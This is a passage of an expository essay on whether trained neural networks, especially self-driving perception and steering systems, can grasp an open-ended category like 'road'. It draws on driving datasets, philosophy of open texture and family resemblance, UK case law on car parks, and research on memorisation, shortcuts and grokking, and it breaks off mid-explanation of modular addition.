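# Can a learned system grasp an open-ended category such as "road"?

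## Learned driving systems and the dispute about "road"

An automated driving system uses sensors and software to steer a vehicle in place of a human driver. Among other things, it has to distinguish the ground a car can use from the pavements, verges and ditches around it. Developers now use neural networks for much of this job. These are programs whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers. To train a network, developers run it on recorded examples and adjust the numbers until its output comes close to what human drivers did or what people labelled in the recordings. The examples are finite, but the vehicle in use meets surfaces as varied as dirt tracks, unmarked car parks and flooded lanes.

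Philosophers, programmers and engineers disagree about whether such a program, once trained, has a concept of road or only a store of the roads in its examples. Having the concept means being able to sort things, including things never met before, as roads or not. The question matters more for "road" than for "square on a chessboard" because road is an open-ended category, one whose members nobody can list in advance. People build new roads all the time, and a farm track or a dry riverbed can serve as one for a season.

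### From a camera image to a label or a steering command

A camera image reaches the computer as a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. A neural network passes this grid through a series of layers. In each layer the program multiplies the incoming numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to each sum and sends the results to the next layer. The same arithmetic can find roads in a street scene or tumours in a scan, depending on the weights.

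One common output is a label for every pixel. The network scores each label on a fixed list (road, pavement, car, sky and so on) and assigns the pixel the label with the highest score. The shortest useful list is "drivable" and "not drivable". People have to supply the correct labels for training. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes 5,000 street images, mostly from German cities, in which annotators outlined every region by hand, taking more than an hour and a half per image. Their written definition of "road" covered horizontal surfaces "on which cars usually drive". Grass, soil and sand were labelled "terrain", and flat ground that fitted no other label was labelled "ground". The boundaries of the category were therefore slightly unclear even in German city centres, but when different annotators labelled the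 same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels.

A network can also skip the labels and produce a steering command directly. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that the team built at the chipmaker NVIDIA to do this. It took images from one front-facing camera and produced one number, 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius, so zero means straight ahead. The team wanted to avoid picking out features such as lane markings by hand and writing "if, then, else" rules about them.

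Training went as follows. The program computed a steering command for a recorded image and compared it with the command that the human driver had given at that moment. The squared difference between the two served as the error, *E*. A procedure called backpropagation then worked out, for each weight *w*, how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and moved the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

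*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the size of the step. Repeating these small corrections over many images turns a useless set of weights into a useful one. Pixel labelling works the same way, except that the error measures how far the scores are from the annotators' labels. The annotators work from a written definition of road, but nobody puts that definition, or any other, into the program.

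The NVIDIA network had about 250,000 weights, which is few for a program that handles whole images. It needed so few because it reused them. In its early layers, a five-by-five-pixel grid of weights slid across the image, so the network could recognize a pattern it had learned in one corner anywhere else in the image.

### What the training examples cover

Engineers train a network on one part of their data, the training data, and measure its performance on a part it has never processed, the test data. They do this because low error on the training images is weak evidence of how well the network will handle new streets. Cordts and colleagues split the Cityscapes images into 2,975 for training, 500 for tuning and 1,525 for testing. No city was in more than one group, so memorising the streets of the training cities would not help a network on the test.

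Generalisation is correct behaviour on cases outside the training data. A test of this kind measures a modest form of it, because the test cities are new but the country, camera and weather are much the same. Engineers say that the training and test images come from the same training distribution, which is the range of situations, with their frequencies, from which the examples were drawn. Every such range has gaps. Cordts and colleagues chose not to record in heavy rain or snow, so a snow-covered street is out-of-distribution for a network trained on their images, meaning that such scenes appear rarely or never in the training distribution. NVIDIA's engineers encountered a less obvious gap. People mostly drive in the middle of their lane, so recordings of human driving contain very few images of a car drifting off the road, when good steering matters most. Bojarski and colleagues filled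 the gap with artificially shifted and rotated images, paired with commands that would bring the car back within two seconds.

How much it can cost to leave the training distribution became clear when Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018), in *IDD*, tested a Cityscapes-trained network on images from in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad. They scored it by intersection over union. For the label "road", this takes all the pixels that either the network or the annotators marked as road, and asks what share both marked:

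IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels correctly marked as road, FP the number wrongly marked as road, and FN the number of road pixels missed. The network scored 98% for road on Cityscapes and 72% on the Indian images. In some of the errors that Varma and colleagues show, the network marked flat ground beside the carriageway as road, though it was not necessarily safe to drive on. Their dataset gives such ground a separate label, "drivable fallback".

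A score of 72% is less impressive than it may sound. As a control, Cordts and colleagues marked the same pixels as road in every picture in their Cityscapes dataset, without using the picture itself. This scored 80%, presumably because the street fills the lower part of nearly every frame.

Rare situations cause trouble in familiar cities too. The many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common are called the long tail. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often they occur in driving by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The researchers ran an automatic filter over logs of about 6.4 million miles to find difficult scenes, such as furniture or animals in the lane, a falling scooter or a flock of birds. People then checked the results and kept around 0.03% of the driving, or about one mile in every three thousand. A private motorist could go months without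 such a mile. Waymo (2026) reports more than 200 million miles of driving, which at the same rate would include some 60,000 such miles.

### What maps, lidar and cameras contribute

A self-driving car can use a prepared map as well as its cameras to find the road. In 2014 Google's self-driving car, the forerunner of Waymo's, drove itself only where a special vehicle had already scanned the exact route, including driveways, and people and computers had gone through the data metre by metre. Google then had maps for a few thousand miles of road, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hidden Obstacles for Google's Self-Driving Cars* (2014). On such a route, people have mostly decided where the road is before the car sets off, and the car has to work out its position on the map. Waymo's cars still locate themselves by matching live sensor data to detailed maps, according to Automotive Dive's report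 on the sixth-generation equipment, which has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Because maps can go out of date, Google's 2014 car would not have obeyed a traffic light that had gone up overnight.

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. It supplies depth and three-dimensional shape (Waymo, 2021), while cameras pick out visual features. A kerb or ditch therefore shows up in lidar data even where there is no paint, and cameras pick up painted lines even on flat ground.

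Companies disagree about how much of this a car needs and how much of the driving to hand to a single network. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing networks that go from raw sensor data to steering commands, much as NVIDIA's did, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo told Axios that it had tried purely end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so. Its own cars also depend on learning, so any limits learning has apply in some degree to all these companies. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a trained network that combines camera, lidar and radar data, with a second model for scenes that need more interpretation.

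### Daylight's objection and the reply

Edgar Daylight, who writes on the history of computing, made the case against in a blog post, *Wittgenstein — cars — Turing* (2016). In his example, a human driver steers around a big rock in the lane but drives straight over a crumpled newspaper, whereas a self-driving car will try to drive around both. The example came from Google's own project. MIT Technology Review had reported in 2014 that the car's sensors could not distinguish a rock from a crumpled piece of paper. It also reported that the project's director, Chris Urmson, thought such problems might remain simply because engineers had not yet worked on them.

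Daylight wrote that people in the car industry tend to answer that one can add a rule for the newspaper, and then another for each further "corner case". He objected that the software would then grow with every case added. He thought a good program should be a model of the world that is much smaller than the world, a "compressed representation" of everything that follows from the model. The industry's proposal looked to him more like enumeration, which covers a category by storing its cases one by one, without a rule that applies to other cases.

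Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do*, accused early AI researchers of assuming that everyday know-how can be written out as facts and instructions. He thought such a list could never be completed because, on his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein, our explanations of what we do eventually run out, and we then fall back on shared practice and say "this is what we do". The Cityscapes definition of road gives this view some support. It defines road as surfaces on which cars *usually* drive, which refers to what drivers do and not to how the ground looks.

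On Daylight's own site, a reader commenting as kdegrave pointed out in reply that perception in these vehicles relies largely on machine learning. Engineers can add the newspaper to the training set without enlarging the model. If the data grow tenfold, it helps to enlarge the model a bit, but usually by much less than tenfold. kdegrave added that a trained model usually is the compressed representation Daylight was asking for.

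The commenter is right on the main point. NVIDIA's 72 hours of driving, sampled at ten frames a second, come to at most 2.6 million images, more than ten for every weight in the network. The network is too small to store a list of those images, and training it on more would change the values of its weights but not how many it has. Similarly, when Varma and colleagues trained the same network design on Indian images instead of German ones, it scored 92% for road on Indian streets, though nobody had programmed in a rule about muddy verges.

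Cordts and colleagues even tried something close to pure enumeration. For each test image they looked up the stored training annotation that best matched a very coarse version of the correct answer, and offered it as the prediction. Despite that glimpse of the answer, the method averaged 21% over 19 labels, against 65% for a trained network. (For road alone the gap was narrower, 85% to 97%, which is less surprising given how well a fixed guess does.)

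The commenter's claim about growth has held up less well, at least for a related task. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 networks at Waymo to predict how cars, cyclists and pedestrians will move. For a given amount of computing *C*, the best number of weights grew as *C*^0.63 and the best number of examples as *C*^0.44. These exponents imply that ten times the data works best with roughly 27 times the weights, which is well above linear growth. The result still does not support Daylight's picture, because it concerns how best to use computing power and does not imply that each new case needs its own space. The largest network had 118 million weights, fewer than the 541 million examples in the dataset (many of them overlapping), each of which covered 16 seconds of traffic.

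Daylight replied in the comments that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, still fails on corner cases. He quoted a newspaper article on how easily people foresee that a glass at the edge of a table will fall. This is a better objection than the one about size, because a rule can be compact and still wrong, as it was in the network that marked Indian roadsides as road.

He continued the argument in *Cars and Automatic Programming* (2018), asking whether a self-driving car could learn to drive in both Mumbai and New York, as a young human driver can. The results from Bangalore and Hyderabad partly support him. The retrained network did well, but it needed some 7,000 hand-labelled Indian images, which no young driver needs. A second commenter on the 2016 post had already suggested that the difference might arise because people start with abilities shaped by millions of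 years of evolution.

Daylight's argument conflates the question of whether a finite system can have a concept of road at all with the question of whether present systems have it well enough to drive. A car that swerves around a newspaper shows that its makers have not solved the problem, but it doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable. On a typical drive in New Jersey, where its makers had collected most of their data, the NVIDIA car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. This is some evidence that a quarter of a million parameters can encode a usable rule for following roads, but a human still had to steer for more than a minute in every hour.

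## What makes a category open-ended

Philosophers use "open-ended" for several different properties. Ayn Rand called concepts "open-end" because "table", for example, covers all tables, including those that nobody has built yet. Margalit, in *Open Texture*, uses almost the same word when he summarises an argument that no set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in every possible situation. That argument is about whether there is always an answer about what belongs to a category, whereas Rand was concerned with how many things belong. People also call a category open-ended because its borders are blurred, or because what belongs to it depends on someone's purpose.

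A category can have any one of these four properties without the other three. "Road" has all of them, so it is easy to argue from one and draw a conclusion about another.

### Unlimited membership

A category has unlimited membership if no finite list could contain all its members. The even numbers are a clear example, yet a short rule decides every case, including numbers that nobody has ever written down: *n* is even if *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*. There are no borderline cases, nobody will discover a whole number that is neither even nor odd, and whether 14 is even doesn't depend on what anyone wants to do with it.

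Some claims about a category are hard to check because it has endless members. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody can verify it by trying the even numbers one after another. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, takes this example from the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann. It illustrates that people can define a category completely and still be unable to check a claim about all its members. Similarly, even with a perfect definition of "road", no company could test a car on every road.

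*Ayn Rand's Theory of Concepts* (Gotthelf, 2014) sets out Rand's attempt to explain how a person gets from a few examples to an unlimited category. A child notices that two tables, though they differ in shape, differ less from each other than either does from a chair. The child keeps what the tables have in common, a flat level surface with supports, and leaves out their particular measurements. Rand called this measurement-omission. She stressed that the measurements "must exist in some quantity, but may exist in any quantity". The child therefore retains a range, and a table the child has never seen falls somewhere within it.

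One can write a simplified version of the result as a rule. If *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ are a thing's measurements, it belongs to the category when

*a*ᵢ ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ for every *i*

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the lowest and highest values allowed for each measurement. A handful of numbers then covers an endless supply of tables. The formula doesn't explain where the limits come from. Part of Rand's answer was practical, since what people use tables for restricts the shapes a table can have. In the same way, the limits on a road's width or slope would depend on what is going to travel along it.

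Rand also held that only human beings can form concepts and that a concept is incomplete until it has a word. If she was right, a driving system cannot, by definition, have the concept "road". Register, in *The Universality and Employment of Concepts*, objects that she confuses concepts with words. He draws on the philosopher H. H. Price, who thought that a concept is fundamentally a capacity to recognise instances. Small children respond suitably to things before they can name them, and they could hardly learn the names otherwise. This argument works well for a category like "road", which people can recognise by looking, though Register concedes that it works less well for "inflation". It also makes tests of what a machine can recognise relevant to whether it has the concept.

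### Blurred borders

A category has blurred borders if competent speakers who know all the relevant facts still cannot settle some ordinary cases. "Heap" is the ancient example. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But removing 999,999 grains one at a time leaves a single grain, which is not a heap.

"Pink" can have blurred borders without being open-ended in any other way. A typical computer screen can show about 16.8 million colours (256 × 256 × 256), each defined by three whole numbers. The list is finite, and no unforeseen colour will ever appear on it. People will still disagree about which colours are pink, even when they use the word for the same purpose.

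A rule can remove this sort of doubt. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) gives the example of agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. Cordts and colleagues similarly gave the annotators of the Cityscapes street scenes a written definition of "road".

Blurred borders are easy to confuse with what Ludwig Wittgenstein called family resemblance. In sections 65 to 71 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he asked what all games have in common. Many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall neither wins nor loses. Some games take skill and others only luck. Wittgenstein found no feature that all games share, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family. He compared such a concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, though no single fibre runs its whole length.

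It may seem that a category of this kind cannot have an exact rule, but it can. Suppose that a club admits anyone who meets at least two of three conditions. Some members meet the first and second, some the second and third, and some the first and third, so there is no condition that all of them meet. Membership is nevertheless exact. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are each 1 when a person meets the condition and 0 otherwise, the rule is

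*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≥ 2

A neural network can compute this in a single layer. "Road" is much messier than the club, but the lack of a shared feature does not by itself mean that no rule can define it.

Wittgenstein also thought that the concept "game" has blurred borders but is still useful. People can draw a sharp boundary for a special purpose, but they used the word before anyone drew one. The logician Gottlob Frege had compared a concept to an area and held that an area without clear boundaries is not an area at all. Wittgenstein replied that pointing to a spot and telling someone to stand roughly there can be useful.

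Wittgenstein also made a point about teaching that is relevant to machines trained on examples. He thought that explaining "game" by giving examples is not inferior to giving a definition, because a learner can misunderstand a definition too. The learner has to go on to use the examples in the intended way. It is harder to explain how any set of examples could determine what that way is, and he spent much of the rest of the book on that question.

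### Open texture

Waismann belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who wanted to tie the meaning of statements to how people verify them. In his article "Verifiability" (1945), he argued that most statements about the world can never be verified conclusively, and he introduced the idea of open texture to explain why. Shapiro and Roberts define a word *P* as having open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of *P* nor any other fact determines whether *P* applies to *a*. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead. Nothing people have done with the word "cat" so far determines whether this would be an extraordinary cat or a new species, because they have always been able to assume that cats don't do such things.

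A word can have open texture even if nobody ever hesitates over how to use it. Waismann's example was "gold", which chemists could identify by its spectrum. They still would not have readily known whether to call a substance gold if it passed every test for gold but also gave off a new kind of radiation. He thought that more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but not open texture. Shapiro and Roberts explain the difference by saying that people know how to make a word like "tall" more precise, but do not know where the next unforeseen case will come from.

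The philosopher Simon Blackburn's example, "mother", shows that open texture can occur alone. For most of history, "the woman who is this child's natural mother" picked out exactly one person. There were no borderline cases, and the answer did not depend on the speaker's purpose. Then doctors learned to transfer an embryo to a woman who had not produced the egg, so one woman could supply the egg and another could give birth. The old usage did not determine which of them was the mother.

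Some philosophers would reject the example of gold. Following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, they hold that "gold" refers to a natural kind, whose nature scientists can discover, so future chemists could find out whether the strange substance was gold. This reply doesn't help much with "road". People make roads, or adopt them, for their own use, and Shapiro and Roberts find open texture intuitively right for artefacts such as cars and houses. Suppose that commuters began to fly along marked corridors a hundred metres up. They could not find out whether the corridors were roads by inspecting the air. They could agree on an answer, let "road" take on two meanings, or coin a new term, the three remedies that Shapiro and Roberts list.

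Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The distinction matters for driving. A driver who doesn't know the depth of the water on a lane is missing a fact that a measuring stick would supply. Someone who wonders whether the flying corridor is a road might already know all the facts. Driving engineers mostly worry about problems of knowledge and judgement. The furniture and animals that Waymo's researchers found in traffic lanes were rare, but they raised no doubt about what "road" means.

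The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied open texture to the law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. An ordinary car is in the core of "vehicle", but roller skates and toy cars are in what he called the penumbra, where the rule gives no clear answer. Ogleznev points out that lawyers mostly use the example for familiar fringe cases, which are unlike Waismann's giant cat. So roller skates illustrate blurred borders better than open texture. Hoverboards, also on Ogleznev's list of doubtful vehicles, are closer to what Waismann had in mind, since a lawmaker in 1961 would hardly have considered them.

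Hart thought that lawmakers have not fully decided what they want, because they cannot foresee every combination of facts. When a child brings an electric toy car to a park that bans vehicles, someone has to choose between a quiet park and the child's enjoyment. The choice settles the case and also makes the aim of the rule more definite.

### Dependence on purpose

A category depends on purpose if the same thing, with the same properties, belongs to it for one task and not for another. Shapiro and Roberts note that cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, but for a biologist it makes more sense to group them with oranges. The category "piece" in chess depends on purpose but is not open-ended in any other way. Pawns count as pieces when someone checks that a set has all 32, but not when a player complains of having lost a piece. The set is finite, nobody confuses a pawn with a knight, and the rules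 leave no room for an unforeseen thirty-third piece.

Open-ended categories need not be arbitrary. On Register's reading of Rand, things belong to a category because of both their own natures and the needs of the person classifying them. Once the purpose is fixed, whether something belongs can be a matter of fact. Whether something is a road is therefore a function *f*(*x*, *p*) of the ground *x* and the purpose *p*. A network trained on photographs with the single label "road" receives *x* but not *p*. The people who wrote the labelling instructions chose the purpose, which may not be the one that matters when a car has to decide where to go.

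### Three meanings of "road"

In driving, "road" can mean ground that looks like a road, ground that a vehicle can cross, or ground that it may lawfully use.

Annotators mostly go by appearance when they outline the road in a photograph. They can use paint, kerbs, texture and the position of the traffic, but they cannot test whether the surface would support a lorry. If water has washed away the soil beneath intact asphalt, the street still looks like a road, and a reasonable annotator would label it as one.

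Engineers call the second property traversability, meaning whether and how easily a given vehicle can cross a piece of ground. In an early account, "A Theoretical Field-Analysis of Automobile-Driving" (1938), the psychologist James J. Gibson and Laurence Crooks proposed that drivers steer by a "field of safe travel", the paths that the car can take unimpeded at that moment. The field extends ahead of the car like a tongue, bends around obstacles and moves with the car. Gibson and Crooks insisted that it exists whether or not the driver is aware of it, so a driver can be wrong about where it ends.

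They also described a smaller zone inside the field, the minimum distance in which the driver could stop. The car is going too fast if this zone reaches beyond the end of the field. On level ground, leaving out the driver's reaction time, the braking distance is

*d* = *v*² / (2*μg*)

Here *v* is the speed, *μ* measures the grip between tyre and surface, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 72 km/h, a car needs about 29 metres to stop on dry asphalt, where *μ* is typically 0.7, and about 204 metres on ice, where *μ* is 0.1. Whether a stretch of ground is safe to drive on therefore depends on the vehicle and its speed as well as the surface. Once these are fixed, the answer depends mostly on physics and little on the meaning of words.

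For the third meaning, judges have had to argue about the borders of "road" in unusual detail. In *Clarke v Kato; Cutter v Eagle Star Insurance Company Ltd* (1998), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, had to decide whether two car parks were roads. An uninsured driver had hit Ellen Clarke while she sat on a kerb at the side of an open-air car park in Grimsby. Stuart Cutter was sitting in a parked car in a multi-storey car park in Tunbridge Wells when the driver lit a cigarette and ignited gas leaking from a can of lighter fuel. The insurers were liable only if the cars were in use on a road, which Parliament had defined as "any highway and any other road to which the public has access". Because the definition contains the word it defines, the judges had to work out for themselves what an ordinary road is.

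Lower courts had disagreed. The trial judge in Clarke's case thought the car park alone was not a road, but that it formed a line of communication together with a covered passage leading to some shops. In Cutter's case the county court judge decided the multi-storey was not a road, but the Court of Appeal overruled him because it considered the parking bays part of the carriageway. The Law Lords then held unanimously that neither car park was a road. They knew the decision would have wide effects, since "road" appears throughout British traffic law, and had adjourned the first hearing to get independent legal advice.

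Lord Clyde gave the reasons, which Lord Justice Rose later quoted at length in the High Court's *Brewer v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2004). A road has identifiable sides and leads from one point to another. Its proper function is to let traffic move along it to a destination, whereas a car park is for vehicles to stand and wait. People can park on a road or drive across a car park, but Lord Clyde considered these uses incidental. He accepted that a car park might exceptionally qualify as a road. But he would not stretch a familiar word to achieve the legislation's aims, and he did not think "road" was evidently ambiguous. That is a little surprising, because judges in the lower courts had disagreed about the same building.

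The ruling apparently put the United Kingdom in breach of European directives on motor insurance, according to Insurance Law Monthly's *Motor Vehicle Insurance*. New regulations took effect in April 2000 and extended compulsory insurance to any "other public place". The government had added a second category instead of changing the meaning of "road", much as people might coin a new word for the flying corridors.

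The older wording still mattered elsewhere. In 2002 police stopped a disqualified driver in the car park of Peterborough station with more than three times the legal limit of alcohol in his blood. Prosecutors charged him with driving while disqualified and drink-driving, both "on a road", and did not widen the drink-driving charge to cover other places. Railway staff drove through the car park to reach the staff car park, but Lord Justice Rose held that this did not make it a road, and the High Court quashed both convictions.

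The legal definition of a road therefore does not quite match the ground that a car may lawfully use. Customers may drive into a station car park, which is not normally a road. A public footpath, where cars generally may not go, is a highway and therefore counts as a road under the 1988 definition. Even the public's right to be somewhere can be unclear. In *Bowen and others v Isle of Wight Council* (2021), both sides agreed that Guildford Road was a road in ordinary language and that the public used it without permission. The claimants argued that the owners' toleration of this use was enough. A self-driving car has the narrower task of determining whether it may be in a particular place at a particular time, but this still depends on facts about owners, signs and statutes that are not visible in the surface.

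### Seven hard cases

The last column of the table gives the kind of open-endedness that each case tests most directly. Several cases involve more than one.

| Case | Does it look like a road? | Can a vehicle cross it? | May a vehicle lawfully use it? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert track | Partly: ruts, but no paint or clear edges | An off-road vehicle often can; a low car may get stuck | Depends on the landowner and local law | Unlimited membership: drivers can wear a new track at any time |
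| Beach | No | Often on firm sand, with more difficulty on soft sand; tides change the answer | Only where local rules allow it | Purpose: a route for a lifeguard's truck but not for commuters |
| Frozen lake | Usually not, unless someone has cleared and marked a route | Depends on the ice and the vehicle's weight | Depends on local rules | Open texture, for people whose use of "road" has never had to cover ice |
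| Wet concrete | Yes | Not without sinking in or damaging it | Normally not until the builders open it | Purpose: a road to a mapmaker but not yet to a driver |
| Flooded lane | Partly: water may hide the surface and edges | Depends on depth, current and vehicle | Usually, unless the authorities have closed it | Blurred borders: no exact depth separates safe from unsafe |
| Closed ramp | Yes | Often | Not for ordinary traffic | Purpose: open to a repair crew but not to other drivers |
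| Tram tracks | Yes if the rails run in a street; less so on loose stone | Usually in a street; a car may get stuck on loose stone | Depends on whether trams share the lane | Blurred borders: layouts range from ordinary streets to separate railways |

Wet concrete and a closed ramp may look exactly like a road. A network that labelled every pixel as a careful annotator would could therefore still send a car the wrong way. This mistake would not show that the network had a poor grasp of what roads look like. To avoid it, the car would need other evidence, such as a barrier, a worker's signal or an up-to-date map, and would have to give that evidence more weight than how the surface looks.

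The flooded lane is difficult for a different reason. No exact depth separates passable from impassable water, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. This blurred border need not be a serious obstacle, because a driver can choose a cautious limit and turn back well before the doubtful range. The limit is useful only if the driver can estimate the depth, which is a problem of knowledge. A desert track also raises a question of degree, because no particular number of passing vehicles turns wheel marks into a road. The track would also do badly on Lord Clyde's test if the ruts spread out so far that nobody could identify its sides.

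Of the seven cases, only the frozen lake plausibly involves open texture, and only for some speakers. In Finland and northern Canada people drive on official ice roads every winter, so their use of the word already covers the case. Someone could invent stranger examples, and Waismann was right that no definition would anticipate them all. But an argument from open texture that machines cannot master "road" relies on the kind of case drivers meet least often. Three of the seven depend mainly on purpose, which engineers can specify by giving the system the vehicle's weight, its destination and whether it has permission to use a closed ramp.

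## Stored cases, learned rules and shortcuts

A network that marks the road correctly in a photograph may have stored that photograph and its answer during training, may have learned a rule that holds for roads in general, or may be using a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not define the category. The commenter who answered Daylight argued that a trained network is a compact model, not a list of cases. But a shortcut is compact too, so a small network that scores well may still not have learned what a road is.

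### What a network may have acquired

Let *C*(*x*) be the correct answer for an input *x*, and *f*(*x*) the network's answer.

- With a stored table, *f*(*x*) = *C*(*x*) for the training examples, and the answer to anything else is a guess.
- With a rule for the whole category, *f*(*x*) = *C*(*x*) for every *x*, whether or not anything like it occurred in training.
- With a shortcut, *f*(*x*) = *C*(*x*) for nearly every *x* in the training distribution, but *f* goes wrong where the feature and the category come apart.

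*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives the example of a network that distinguishes huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. The fixed guess that scored 80% on Cityscapes relies on an even cruder shortcut, the road's usual position in the frame, so it would fail if someone tilted the camera.

Freiesleben, like Price, thinks that part of having a concept is recognising what it covers and performing the tasks that go with it. A child has learned addition if she can solve moderately difficult sums she has never seen before. She may have learned it only in part, and be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, also ties concepts to abilities and doesn't require consciousness. He adds that a concept has a meaning as well as a set of things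 it covers. To have the meaning of "cat", a network would need to represent some of the connections between "cat" and other concepts, for example that cats are animals and usually have fur.

A stored table meets neither standard. A shortcut is harder to judge, because a network that uses one can sort most things correctly. If having a concept comes in degrees, the useful question is how wide a range of cases the network's rule works for.

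### Three kinds of test

An ordinary test set can reveal that a system has only stored its training cases, but not that it has learned a shortcut, because the test images come from the same distribution as the training images and have the same snow in the background. Detecting a shortcut requires cases that separate the feature from the category, such as a husky on a lawn. The Indian street scenes happened to include some cases like this, and the errors on flat roadsides are what one would expect if the network had partly learned "flat ground between the buildings".

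Researchers can also look inside the network to see how it works. Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept: the part becomes active when the concept applies, and removing or changing it changes what the network can do with the concept. Activity alone is weak evidence. Räz discusses a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars, in which researchers found a unit that responded to aeroplanes, though nobody had given the network that label. Räz objects that the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that no human uses, and he doubts that single units store them.

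The remaining test is to compare a system's stated rule with its behaviour. A language model can output a rule in words or as a program, and testers can check whether its other answers fit that rule. They need to check because the stated rule may not be the one that produced the original answer. A steering network outputs only one number, so testers have to infer its rule from its behaviour.

### How much a network can store

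Networks can store individual cases. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed that image networks could fit labels, such as "ship" or "frog", that had been assigned to pictures at random. Random labels follow no rule, so a network that gets every training picture right must have stored the answers. Yet networks of this kind do well on new pictures when the labels are true. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) describes the finding as a challenge to classical statistics, which suggests that a model flexible enough to fit noise will do badly on new data.

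Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a network can hold. They treat data as memorised to the extent that having the model makes a shorter description of the data possible:

memorised information = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *θ*)

*H*(*X*) is the number of bits needed to describe the dataset *X* without the model, and *H*(*X* | *θ*) is the number needed with the trained model *θ*.

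Researchers trained small language models on random sequences, so the models had nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. Each sequence had 64 symbols from a set of 2,048, or 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the amount a model stored rose until it reached a ceiling roughly proportional to its number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so the models did not use most of the extra precision to store the sequences.

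The exact figure depends on the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, based on artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with random labels on another family of small networks, which gave about 0.8 bits per weight. The estimates agree more closely that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

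Real text has patterns, so a model can also generalise from it. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on small amounts of text mostly stored particular passages. Near the point where the data contained as much information as the model could hold, performance on new text got worse. With more data than that, performance improved quickly and the models stored less about individual passages. With enough data, a model could complete passages from its training set only about as often as passages it had never processed. The team mentions the possible explanation that a model without room for every example has to share information between examples.

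At the estimated capacity of 3.6 bits per weight, NVIDIA's steering network could have stored about a third of a bit for each training image, which isn't enough to record whether the driver was steering left or right. This is a rough estimate, because Morris and colleagues measured a different type of network, but the actual capacity would have to be many times higher for a complete table to fit.

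### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

We can't tell what a network learned instead of a table just from knowing that it lacked the space to store one. Researchers have worked this out in detail for one small task, modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 70 + 60 makes 17, because 130 − 113 = 17.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 6 comes after 5 or that the symbols stood for quantities.

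The network quickly got every training pair right but did badly on pairs left out of training, as a stored table of the training pairs would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those left-out pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Lack of room can't explain the change. The network had more than 220,000 weights, nearly as many as NVIDIA's steering network, and a table of some 3,830 answers needs only about 26,000 bits. The team had, however, trained it with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. In simplified form, the correction to a weight becomes

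*w* ← (1 − *ηλ*)*w* − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*

*η* is the step size, as before, and *λ* is the strength of the decay. With the team's values of *η* = 0.001 and *λ* = 1, each weight shrank by a thousandth per step unless the error term in the update offset the decay. This penalises solutions that need large weights. A table needs separate adjustments for every stored pair, whereas a general method uses the same weights for all of them. Without weight decay or something similar, the network did not grok.

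#### The method it learned

The network learned to add by turning around circles. For a whole-number frequency *k*, it represented the number *a* by two values:

cos(*ω*ₖ*a*) and sin(*ω*ₖ*a*), where *ω*ₖ = 2π*k*/113

They give the position of a clock hand after *a* steps, if each step turns the hand by *k*/113 of a full circle. The network represented *b* in the same way. Its middle layers then combined the two turns, using identities from school trigonometry:

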